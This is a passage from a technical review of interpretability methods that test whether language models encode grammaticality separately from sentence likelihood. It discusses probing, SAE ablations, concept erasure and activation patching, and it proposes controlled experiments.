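Li and Kim's decorrelation test deals with likelihood directly by fitting probes to sentences in which the usual relation between grammaticality and likelihood is reversed. For each dataset they wanted to test on, they drew the fitting sentences from the other datasets in three ways:

| Condition | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
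| Baseline | Any | Any |
| Counter | The least probable 20% | The most probable 20% |
| Favour | The most probable 20% | The least probable 20% |

The Counter condition relies on how heavily likelihood depends on the message. In the earlier example, an ungrammatical sentence with a common message had a surprisal of 21.4 nats, while a grammatical sentence with a rare message had 23.0. A probe fitted to many sentences like these can't learn to treat low likelihood as a sign of ungrammaticality, because the ungrammatical sentences in this set are the more likely ones.

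Li and Kim expected a probe that tracked only probability to fall to chance in the Counter condition. It might do even worse, because it would have learned that unlikely sentences are grammatical, while in the test data grammatical sentences are more likely on average. The two-number example shows how this could happen. If we fit the probe to the common sentence with the error (4, 3) and the rare correct one (5, 5), the difference is 1 in a and 2 in b. The probe then scores the common correct sentence 6 and its ungrammatical partner 10, so it ranks the ungrammatical sentence as more grammatical.

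In real models, by contrast, the average change in accuracy from the Baseline to the Counter condition ranged from a drop of 3.19 points to a gain of 6.12, depending on the model. In the Favour condition, it ranged from a drop of 2.61 points to a gain of 1.53, so strengthening the link with likelihood didn't help much. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that succeeded in the Baseline condition also succeeded in the Counter condition.

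These probes aren't very accurate. In five of the strongest models, they averaged 66.6% for English, or 16.6 points above chance, so a drop of 3.19 points would be about a fifth of that margin. But this was the largest drop among 25 models, and a probe that relied only on likelihood should have lost the whole margin. The test is therefore strong evidence that the probes detect more than the likelihood of the sentence.

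The Counter condition is a weaker test of whether a probe responds to surprise at a particular word. "\*The keys is on the table" can be among the more probable sentences in a collection because it is short and ordinary, but "is" is still surprising in that position. A probe that responded to such words could still work to some extent in the Counter condition, although rare correct sentences also contain surprising words. If the probabilities are plain sums over tokens, the most probable sentences will also tend to be short, and the test then reverses sentence length as much as surprisal per word. Matching the sentences used to fit the probe for length and for the surprisal of their most surprising word would fix both problems.

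### Truth, plausibility and other properties

People may also find a sentence odd because it is false, implausible or hard to picture. Li and Kim checked whether their probes detect this kind of oddness with 26 datasets that contrast grammatical sentences by truth, by how possible the described event is, or by people's ratings of qualities such as imageability.

Probes fitted to grammar succeeded on 11.2% of these datasets, and probes fitted to the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar datasets. Probes fitted to one grammar dataset succeeded on grammar datasets 55.9% of the time. These percentages are shares of successful probes, averaged over models, not accuracies. The transfer between grammar and the other properties was concentrated in a few datasets, so the grammar direction overlaps with some of these properties and is nearly unrelated to the rest.

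Another test used sentences that break a verb's restrictions on meaning, so all of them are odd but only some are ungrammatical. Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost just 1.06 points on average when tested on this set. Together with Wang and colleagues' plausibility test, this is good evidence that the probes don't simply detect nonsense.

To remove the remaining overlap, Li and Kim used boundary tilting. They took a direction φ for another property, computed in the same way as θ, and subtracted the part of θ that lies along it:

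θ_φ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

Li and Kim set φ either to the average of the directions for all 26 datasets or to whichever of those directions was most similar to θ. In both cases, the tilted probe classified grammaticality about as well as the original. As a control, they set φ to the average of 26 directions fitted to other grammar datasets, and accuracy fell to chance. Tilting can therefore make a probe fail when φ contains the information the probe needs.

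The effect of tilting a probe depends on the angle between the two directions, θ and φ. If their cosine is 0.2, the tilted probe keeps 98% of its length and points almost the same way as before, so it was very unlikely to fail. If the cosine is 0.9, the probe keeps only 44% of its length. The result therefore mainly confirms that the grammar directions resemble one another much more than they resemble the directions for other properties.

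Li and Kim didn't tilt the probe away from likelihood itself. One of the 26 datasets, which sorts sentences by people's ratings of frequency, comes close. A more direct test would average the activations separately over high-likelihood and low-likelihood correct sentences, take the difference as φ, and tilt θ away from it. This would take very little compute, because it doesn't require running the models again.

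Together, the two studies make it hard to claim that language models' activations contain no distinction between grammaticality and likelihood. Li and Kim go further and consider it settled that these models are sensitive to grammaticality. That conclusion is premature if "sensitive" means that the distinction affects what a model does, because probes alone can't show that.

### Why the ablations did not find it

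Hardy and Padó's mostly negative result from ablating SAE features doesn't strictly contradict the probing results. A probe can use every number in the activations at once, while the ablations removed only the features ranked highest by one particular score, 15 at a time in the GPT-2 results. But if models do represent grammaticality separately, it is unclear why the ablations showed so little sign of it.

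Part of the answer is that the studies measured different things at different places. Both sets of probes mainly read the activations at the end of the sentence. By then the model has predicted every token that counts towards the sentence's log-likelihood, so changing the activations at the final full stop can't affect it. The direction the probes found could matter a great deal for the next sentence and still have no effect on the quantity Hardy and Padó measured.

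A similar limit applies inside the sentence, where a detector can affect only predictions after the error. In BLiMP's "\*The cats licked itself", the error is in the last word, so removing even a perfect detector would change only the probability of the full stop. For such pairs, Δbad measures very little of what a violation detector could do.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also chose their units by activity at the last token, but zeroing those units did lower accuracy on BLiMP pairs. By the same reasoning, the drop in accuracy must come from what the units do earlier in the sentence. The experiment shows that some units that separate good from bad sentences at the last token also affect earlier predictions, but not that they represent grammaticality separately from likelihood.

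Poor feature selection is another likely cause, since Hardy and Padó's score can rank mixed features, such as *a* in the two-number example, highly. Li and Kim's decorrelation test suggests that the two signals are less mixed in real models than in that example, but they tested only the last layer. Hardy and Padó's features came from layers up to about 85% of the way through each model, where the signals may be more mixed.

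The signal may also be spread over many SAE features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a clear example from a model of physics data. A linear probe predicted the model's error in reconstructing a particle's direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 means no separation, but no single SAE feature passed the researchers' checks for the same property. If a violation signal were divided equally among 300 features, removing 15 of them would remove only 5% of it.

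This would explain why the effects on violating sentences were small, but one also needs the selection problem to explain why correct sentences changed.

### Present in the activations but not used

The remaining possibility is that a model contains information about grammaticality but makes little use of it. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) shows that this can happen with other kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues extracted vectors from language models and used them to steer the models. The vectors contained information about verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing that information changed how likely the models were to use each structure. The vectors also contained signals of prediction error (a mismatch with the model's predictions, not a grammatical mistake), but these signals had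 no causal effect on the models' later output.

Mass-mean directions can also separate cases well but steer behaviour poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how a Llama model handles conflicting instructions. The mass-mean direction separated the cases best, but steering along it scored only 0.156 on a measure of behaviour, compared with 0.530 for the average of several trained probes. Steering along the mass-mean direction also caused refusals and repetition.

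*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports a milder version of this problem. Restricting the probes to directions that strongly affect the model's output lowered median classification accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The original probes therefore relied partly on directions with little influence, although most of the information they used was also available from influential ones.

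The evidence most directly about grammar is more ambiguous. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained probes to recover the syntactic structure of sentences from 32 models, and how well the probes did this didn't predict a model's accuracy on BLiMP. But the probes tested only whether a model represents which words belong together, and a model can do that without representing whether a sentence is grammatical.

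Wang and colleagues also showed their six models a few examples and asked them whether sentences were grammatical. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for all six. So the models don't fully use the information a probe can read, at least when they answer this kind of question. But the six hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the smaller ones answered BLiMP questions almost at random, so they may have just been bad at the task.

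These explanations can all be partly true. The mismatch in measurement certainly contributes, because it follows from the order in which the models process text. Good independent evidence supports poor selection. Spreading is plausible but explains only the weak effects. Nobody yet knows how much of the grammaticality direction is unused, because neither probing study tested whether that direction has any effect.

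### What would tell these explanations apart

A good starting point would be to break the grammaticality direction down into SAE features, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did for a probe that separates true from false statements in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The paper ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour responds to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

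For grammar, the same procedure would replace Hardy and Padó's score with two rankings of features, one by alignment with θ and one by effect on the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences. Because the activations at the end of a sentence can't affect that sentence's log-likelihood, the experiment should also measure the model's predictions for the text that follows. One could place the same second sentence after an ungrammatical sentence and after a grammatical sentence with equal surprisal, and test whether removing the features changes the second sentence's log-likelihood more when it follows the ungrammatical one.

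| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Poor selection | A few features that rank highly on both lists affect violating sentences and leave correct ones almost unchanged |
| Signal spread over many features | The effect on violating sentences grows gradually as more of the probe's features are removed, while correct sentences stay nearly the same |
| Measurement in the wrong place | The violating sentence itself hardly changes, but predictions for the following sentence do |
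| Present but unused | The probe's scores change, but neither the violating sentence nor the text after it does |

The last result would be the hardest to establish, because a model may hold the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that information can survive the removal of a probe's direction, so a small change in behaviour may only mean that the researchers removed too little. They would need to fit a new probe after the removal and confirm that it fails. They would also need to compare the removal with changes of the same size along random directions, a control that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used when steering a model's output language. Wang and colleagues found that even random subsets of activations reveal grammaticality, which suggests that a single removal is unlikely to eliminate all the information about it.

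## Which interventions can separate the two?

An ablation can only be as specific as the features it removes. Ordinary minimal pairs can't separate features for violations from features for low likelihood, so the easiest improvement is to change the sentences researchers use to select features.

### Selecting features at equal likelihood

A crossed set has four groups of sentences: good and likely (GL), good and unlikely (GU), bad and likely (BL), and bad and unlikely (BU). The two likely groups have the same average surprisal, and so do the two unlikely ones. If z̄ is a feature's average activation in a group, the feature gets two scores:

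violation score = ½ [(z̄_BL − z̄_GL) + (z̄_BU − z̄_GU)]

surprisal score = ½ [(z̄_GU − z̄_GL) + (z̄_BU − z̄_BL)]

The three invented features from earlier all scored +1.5 on ordinary pairs, but their scores differ here. In this example, the likely sentences have a surprisal of 30 nats and the unlikely ones 45.

| Feature | GL | GU | BL | BU | Violation score | Surprisal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
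| Violation only | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Surprisal only | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Half of each | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Researchers would keep features with a high violation score and a surprisal score near zero. Suitable sentences shouldn't be hard to find. With the error rates used earlier to illustrate Hu and colleagues' model, an error makes a sentence 2,000 times less likely, so a sentence with an error is about as likely as an error-free one whose message is 2,000 times rarer.

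Li and Kim already fitted probes to two of these groups, GU and BL, in their decorrelation test. Selecting features for ablation in a similar way would be a small extension of their method.

Matching whole sentences on likelihood can favor sentences with errors that a violation detector missed, because an active detector should lower the probability of the words after an error. Matching on surprisal up to and including the wrong word avoids this, because a feature that responds to the error can't change probabilities the model has already assigned.

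Suppose a model gives "is" and "lay" the same probability, 0.002, after "The keys". "The keys is on the table" and "The keys lay on the table" are then equally surprising through the verb, but only the first contains an error. A feature that tracks surprise should respond to both. Because "is" and "lay" also differ in meaning and frequency, the comparison needs many different verbs, and "is" and "are" should each be the error equally often.

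### Removing the likelihood part of a direction

If the candidate is a direction instead of a set of features, researchers can subtract the part that it shares with likelihood. They first fit a likelihood direction u on well-formed text only, for instance by subtracting the average activations of common sentences from those of rare ones. They then take the candidate direction v, remove its projection on u, and ablate only the remainder w:

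w = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The first step is the same calculation as boundary tilting, which Li and Kim applied to a probe. The second step changes the model's activations, so it also tests behaviour.

In the earlier example with two numbers, a and b, the common correct sentence was at (2, 2), the same sentence with an error at (4, 3), and the rare correct sentence at (5, 5). The likelihood direction is u = (5, 5) − (2, 2) = (3, 3), and the candidate from the minimal pair is v = (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1). Since v·u is 9 and ‖u‖² is 18, we subtract half of u from v, which leaves w = (0.5, −0.5).

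| Sentence | Before | After removing v | After removing only w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | (2, 2) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (2, 2) |
| The same sentence with an error | (4, 3) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Rare and correct | (5, 5) | (−1, 2) | (5, 5) |

Removing v disturbs every sentence. Removing w doesn't change either correct sentence, and it makes the ungrammatical one look correct because a and b become equal. But b rises from 3 to 3.5, so later layers process the ungrammatical sentence as slightly more surprising than before.

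This side effect arises because w is a good direction for reading the violation, but a violation at equal surprisal changes the activations along a different direction, (1, 0). Subtracting (a − b) times (1, 0) instead turns (4, 3) into (3, 3), which removes the violation and leaves surprisal at 3. This is an oblique projection, meaning that it reads along one direction and subtracts along another. A crossed set gives the direction to subtract, which is the average difference in activations between bad and good sentences of equal surprisal.

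Both versions fail if grammaticality affects the output through likelihood. Suppose an early layer detects the violation and raises a general surprise signal, here b, from 2 to 3, and later layers read only b. Removing the violation from a after that early layer leaves b at 3, so the output doesn't change. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the violation, although the violation caused the rise in b.

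Repeating the removal at earlier layers, before the model has turned the violation into surprise, can reveal this. Comparing the effects of removing v and w also helps. If removing v has a large effect and removing w has none, the whole effect comes from what v shares with likelihood. This comparison alone can't show whether the violation caused the shared part or merely occurred alongside it.

Likelihood may also be encoded along more than one direction, so after subtracting u, researchers should check whether a new regression can still predict surprisal from the component they plan to ablate.

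### Erasing a property

Concept erasure aims to remove all the linearly available information about a property, as Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing did for parts of speech. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that achieves this. If x is an activation vector and Z is the property to erase, the edited vector is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with Z after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict a categorical Z with a lower average loss than a constant guess. Of all linear edits with this property, this one makes the smallest mean-square change to the activations. The edit is usually an oblique projection. In the two-number example, LEACE fitted to a crossed set computes a − b and subtracts along (1, 0).

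Earlier amnesic probing results for grammatical relations were hard to interpret because removing hundreds of random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the relevant ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated the test on BERT with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average and the average of all the others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent; the intact model scored 94.12.

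| Method | Directions removed | Grammatical relations removed | Random directions removed | Correct labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated deletion | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |

With 41 directions, the random control does almost no damage, so the drops of about 15 and 7 points are much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The last column is less convincing evidence of restoration, because two of its values exceed the intact model's accuracy. The added labels probably supply more information than the removal took away.

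For violations, researchers could erase grammaticality and check whether an error's effect on the following words disappears, or erase likelihood and check whether the effect remains. *LEACE* allows the erased property, Z, to be continuous, so Z can be the log-likelihood itself. The edit then removes a single direction, after which a linear regression can't predict log-likelihood from the activations. Fitting the edit on well-formed text keeps it from also erasing grammaticality. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a related method that erases one property while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label. With grammaticality as the label, SPLINCE could erase likelihood from activations on a mix of grammatical and ungrammatical text.

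LEACE's formula conflicts with the well-formed control because it moves every sentence to the average value of the property, which in a balanced set is half a violation. The common correct sentence therefore moves from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2), and a test for changes in correct sentences would penalize the method for this shift. Adding a constant afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee about classifiers, so researchers can instead move every sentence to the average for well-formed text. The edit is then no longer the smallest possible, but it keeps the average position of correct sentences unchanged.

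The guarantee also covers only linear information at one layer. A later layer may recover the property from a nonlinear pattern, or from other positions in the sentence. *LEACE* addresses part of this with concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at each layer in turn. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance after erasure, because the guarantee concerns average loss and not ranking. So a probe can still score above 0.5 when separating unpaired sentences, even if the researchers made no mistake.

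### Swapping activations

Deleting a feature can put a model into a state that no text produces. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that most conceivable interventions do this, and they instead replace a feature's value with the value it takes on a different input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. They edit the model's activations on one sentence, the base, using the value from another, the source. If the two sentences form a minimal pair, the content they share stays in place.

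Swapping an entire activation vector would transfer everything that differs between the sentences, including likelihood. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction a, of length 1, and swaps only the component along it:

h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·a] a

The model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only *a*, so that the edited model predicts the word that should follow the source. For example, the base might be "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". If changing one component makes the model predict "are" after the base, that component controls the choice of verb at that layer and position.

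Both sentences in this kind of experiment are correct, which largely avoids the problem of unlikely input. However, the experiment is designed to find a feature that supports the rule rather than one that detects violations. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) chose such sentences over BLiMP for *CausalGym* because they wanted to know how a model turns a change in the subject into a change in the verb.

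*CausalGym* has 29 tasks and measures the effect of a swap as a log odds ratio:

log [P′(source word) / P′(base word)] − log [P(source word) / P(base word)]

P′ is the probability after the swap. The effect is a difference in differences, so a flatter distribution can produce a positive value. But flattening can only shrink the model's preference for the base word, not reverse it, so an effect large enough to make the source word more probable than the base word needs another explanation.

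### What a trained direction can do by itself

Because DAS trains on the model's output, it might find a direction that forces the right answer without playing any part in the model's normal processing. Arora and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct verbs with arbitrary words, so that DAS had to make the model predict "dog" for one kind of subject and "give" for the other. No mechanism for this should exist in the model. They defined selectivity as the log odds ratio on the real task minus the one on the arbitrary task. For the largest model, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the averages over tasks were:

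| How they chose the direction | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of it also appears on the arbitrary task. The ordinary probe is more selective. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence without a control like the arbitrary task. Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap can make the arbitrary words less likely.

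Linear discriminant analysis estimates the best linear classifier for groups with equal spread, yet swapping activations along its direction had barely more effect than swapping them along a random one. This fits the difference between reading a feature and writing to it. The direction may also have been poorly estimated, since 400 training examples are few for activations with thousands of dimensions.

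Arbitrary labels such as "dog" and "give" don't test for general fluency. A direction that controls how strongly the model favours common words would fail on these labels but could still succeed on "is" and "are". A second control should therefore use correct words that differ in likelihood but not in agreement.

### Changing one property and leaving others alone

*RAVEL* makes this kind of control part of the score. One test takes a model that continues "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Huang and colleagues call the share of successful changes Cause and the share of other attributes that stay the same Iso, and they average the two:

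Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Averaging Cause and Iso can mislead. A swap that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5, the same as a swap that changes every attribute to the source's value. It is better to report both scores and require each to pass.

For grammar, the target attribute would be whether a sentence contains a grammatical error, and the attribute to preserve would be its likelihood. The Cause score would measure whether the swap removes the effect of an error, and the Iso score would measure whether it preserves the difference between common and rare correct sentences. Because likelihood is continuous, Iso would need a limit on how much that difference may change.

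Huang and colleagues also extended DAS to train for both requirements at once. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, this multi-task version separated attributes better than the other methods they compared. The same idea would apply here if a violation direction were trained with a penalty for changing likelihood among correct sentences. That direction would need to be tested on sentences outside the training set.

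### Swaps for agreement and filler-gap dependencies

Later work has used stronger controls, mostly on features that support a rule. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences like "I know who the man liked", where "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. After "I know that the man liked", the model should predict an object such as "him". They learned directions on some constructions and tested them on others, including questions and relative clauses.

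One of the controls was agreement. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so it had the same possible next words, a full stop or "him", but no filler. A direction that just made full stops more likely should have worked on this second control too. In one-clause sentences, transfer to other filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position, which is good evidence of something more specific than a preference for certain words.

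*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models. Directions for number agreement, gender agreement and filler-gap dependencies affected the same phenomenon in other languages significantly more than they affected other phenomena or arbitrary labels. A general fluency direction should have affected the other phenomena as well. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same swap to study how models learn filler-gap dependencies under developmental constraints.

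A study of islands comes closer to violations. An island is a phrase that a question word normally can't come out of, as in the odd sentence "I know what she hates art and loves". Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, measured how far a model accepts such sentences by comparing surprisal S in four conditions:

[S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)]

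A general preference for objects over gaps cancels out of this score. Over a range of phrases, the score correlated with people's ratings at 0.54 to 0.80 in the 25 models tested. Swaps were then trained only from acceptable sentences, such as "I know what she looked down and saw", into unacceptable ones, because an unacceptable sentence has no correct continuation to use as the label for the reverse swap. As a control, swaps were also trained on the same sentences with the labels flipped, and the effect of these control swaps was subtracted.

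The learned directions had strong effects on phrases outside the training set, so they can be used to control part of what makes these sentences unacceptable to the model. But phrases like "looked down and saw" may also be more familiar to the model than phrases like "baked cookies and won". Repeating the experiment with acceptable and unacceptable phrases of equal surprisal would show whether the directions represent more than familiarity.

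Swaps also work with SAE features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control in 32,000 agreement prompts. Changing the subject's number gives a source prompt that needs a different verb form, while changing the number of a distracting noun gives a control prompt that needs the same verb form. The paper also uses separate templates and words for choosing features and for testing them, which matters because a search through thousands of features will find some that fit particular words by chance.

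### Intervening at the error

Intervening only at the word that creates the violation would leave the shared opening words unedited, whereas Hardy and Padó's ablations affected those words too. For "\*The keys is on the table", researchers would edit the activations at "is" and measure how much the log-probability of "on the table" changes. They would do the same at the verb in the correct sentence.

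This is possible for the BLiMP paradigms with annotated error positions. If the error is in the last word, researchers would need to drop the pair or add a second sentence.

A model may already have copied the information to later words by the layer at which researchers intervene, so an edit at the original word would miss the copy. Arora and colleagues traced how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters uses "no" in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". The information moved from the subject to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to "landed" in later layers. Testing several layers, and editing every position from the error onwards as a comparison, would show whether the information had already moved.

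### Which value to use

Researchers also have to choose a value to replace the feature's activation with. Zero is the simplest, but it suits only features that are normally inactive. The next table reuses the two invented features that showed the fault in Hardy and Padó's ranking. Its entries are the average changes in activation. The sparse feature averages 0.4 on bad sentences and 0 on good ones, and the dense one averages 50.5 on bad sentences and 50 on good ones.

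| Replacement value | Sparse, bad | Sparse, good | Dense, bad | Dense, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.4 | 0 | −50.5 | −50 |
| Mean of all sentences | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Mean of good sentences | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Value from a random good sentence | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same averages but treat individual sentences differently. If the dense feature ranges from 30 to 70 on good sentences, setting it to their mean of 50 can change its value by up to 20, while using the value from a random good sentence (resampled ablation) can change it by up to 40. The model does produce the resampled value on real text, whereas setting several features to their means may create a combination that never occurs. Taking the value from the other sentence in the pair changes only what differs between the two.

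Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results for random units showed that mean ablation isn't always the less disruptive choice, so researchers should report results from more than one kind of replacement.

An experiment on number agreement shows that a feature value of zero can carry meaning. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed plural features from plural subjects in a small Pythia model, and the model produced singular verbs. When they added the features to singular subjects, it produced plural verbs. Features for the singular worked less well, and larger Gemma and Llama models gave similar results. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If so, zeroing a plural feature has much the same effect as swapping in a singular subject, but zeroing a singular feature doesn't make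 the subject plural.

### Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so h = D(z) + e, where e is the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction replaces the activations without adding e back, using the original model as the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's measured effect. Suppose a sentence has a log-likelihood of −30 under the original model and −32 with the reconstruction, and removing the feature from the reconstruction raises it to −31.7. Compared with the original model, the removal appears to lower the log-likelihood by 1.7 nats, although it raised it by 0.3.

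*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this mistake by using the reconstruction as the baseline, as Hardy and Padó did. The comparison is then fair, but it takes place in a damaged model, whose later layers may respond differently from those of the original. Keeping e solves this:

h′ = h + Σ_j (z̃_j − z_j) d_j

The sum runs over the features that researchers edit. For each feature j, z̃_j is its new value and d_j is the direction it writes. If researchers change nothing, the result is exactly the original activation, so the baseline is the intact model.

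The drawback is that e may contain part of the violation signal. That part would survive the edit, so the edit would understate the signal's importance. Swapping only e between the members of a pair would test for this. If the swap removes the effect of the violation, the SAE has missed the relevant information.

### Seeking a double dissociation

A double dissociation for grammar needs two sets of features. Removing set A should reduce the grammatical contrast but preserve differences in likelihood among well-formed sentences, and removing set B should do the reverse.

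The second contrast should use words that don't depend on the rule, such as "fell" and "rusted" after "The keys". If their probabilities are 0.09 and 0.009, their log probabilities differ by 2.3 nats. A temperature of 1.5 flattens the distribution and reduces this gap to 1.5 nats. It also reduces a 4.5-nat gap between "are" and "is" to 3 nats. Both gaps shrink by a third, so if researchers report each change as a share of the original gap, a change in confidence can't produce a dissociation.

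The following table gives the expected effects on the two contrasts, grammatical first and likelihood second.

| How the model works | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation and likelihood act separately | Falls, unchanged | Unchanged, falls |
| Violation acts through likelihood | Falls, unchanged | Both fall |
| A and B carry the same general signal | Both fall | Both fall |

A failed double dissociation doesn't rule out a violation detector, as the middle row shows. If the detector's output passes through general surprise features, removing those features also blocks that output. Kong and colleagues' equal-perplexity experiment is a partial precedent for grammar, but its second contrast used knowledge and reasoning questions rather than well-formed sentences that differ in likelihood.

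### One protocol for error detectors

A single experiment can combine these methods. The design proposed below is for subject-verb agreement, but the same steps would work for other violations with a clear position in the sentence.

1. **Build triples.** Each has a likely correct verb, an unlikely correct verb and an equally unlikely wrong one, as in "The keys are / lay / is on the table". The text after the verb is identical. Use different templates and words for selection and testing.
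2. **Select two sets of features at the verb.** For set A, rank features by their activation on "is" minus their activation on "lay", then keep those with the largest estimated effect on the following words, using a gradient method like Guo and colleagues'. For set B, choose features that are more active on "lay" than on "are" but about equally active on "lay" and "is".
3. **Swap at the verb only.** In the "is" and "lay" sentences, give the features their values from the "are" sentence. In the "are" sentence, use values from another likely correct verb, such as "were". Keep the SAE's reconstruction error.
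4. **Measure Δ,** the change in log-probability of the words after the verb.
5. **Repeat the swap with control features** that match the candidates in activity and in their effect on ordinary text.
6. **Test the correct sentences for equivalence,** so that a noisy result doesn't count as stability.

The main score is a difference in differences that uses the unlikely correct sentence as its control:

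D = [Δ(is) − Δ(lay)]_candidates − [Δ(is) − Δ(lay)]_control

The usual comparison of "is" with "are" isn't enough to separate the two, as the next table shows with invented effects in nats. In this example, the control features have no effect.

| What the candidates carry | Δ(are) | Δ(lay) | Δ(is) | Δ(is) − Δ(are) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation only | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Surprise only | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
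| Both equally | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Information the model doesn't use here | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual comparison gives +0.4 in each of the first three cases, while D distinguishes them. If D has a standard deviation of 1 nat across triples, an 80% chance of detecting an average of 0.2 nats at the 5% significance level requires about 200 triples. The same chance of detecting an average of 0.05 nats requires about 3,100.

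Running the same test with set B and at several layers would show whether a violation acts through surprise. If it does, swapping set A would have an effect in early layers but not in later ones, and swapping set B in the later layers would reduce the effects of both "lay" and "is".

If neither set has an effect, the SAE may have missed the signal. Researchers could then fit a direction to the difference between "is" and "lay" at equal surprisal, and repeat the swap along that direction instead of the features. An effect would suggest that the SAE missed the signal. If there is still no effect, the model may hold the information without using it for the next few words, or it may already have copied it to another position.

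## Does the same confusion arise for targets other than grammar?

Likelihood can also be mistaken for targets other than grammar, and it is often harder to control for in those cases. The two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair carry nearly the same message, so the probability of the message cancels when their log-probabilities are subtracted. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" also differ by one word, but they carry different messages. In Hu and colleagues' model, the log-probabilities of these two sentences differ by log P(m₁) − log P(m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the two messages. This difference varies from pair to pair and can have either sign.

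### Truth and likely text

Researchers can fit a direction to the difference between a model's activations on true and false statements. Since true statements are often more likely text than false ones, that direction may represent how likely the text is instead of whether it is true.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether truth directions in Llama 2 models only represent how likely a text is. If so, a probe fitted to likely and unlikely texts that make no factual claim should also separate true statements from false ones. They used 10,000 such texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to an earlier Llama model.

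Truth was closely correlated with log-probability on some datasets, such as statements about what Spanish words mean, where the correlation was 0.95. But negation can reverse the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. The likelihood probes did worse than guessing on datasets with negative correlations, so the more successful truth probes can't be detecting only likelihood.

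The causal results are less clear. Marks and Tegmark moved the activations at the end of a statement along each direction and measured how the model's answer, "TRUE" or "FALSE", changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a real true one, or the reverse. These are the scores for directions calculated as differences between averages:

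| Direction fitted to | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

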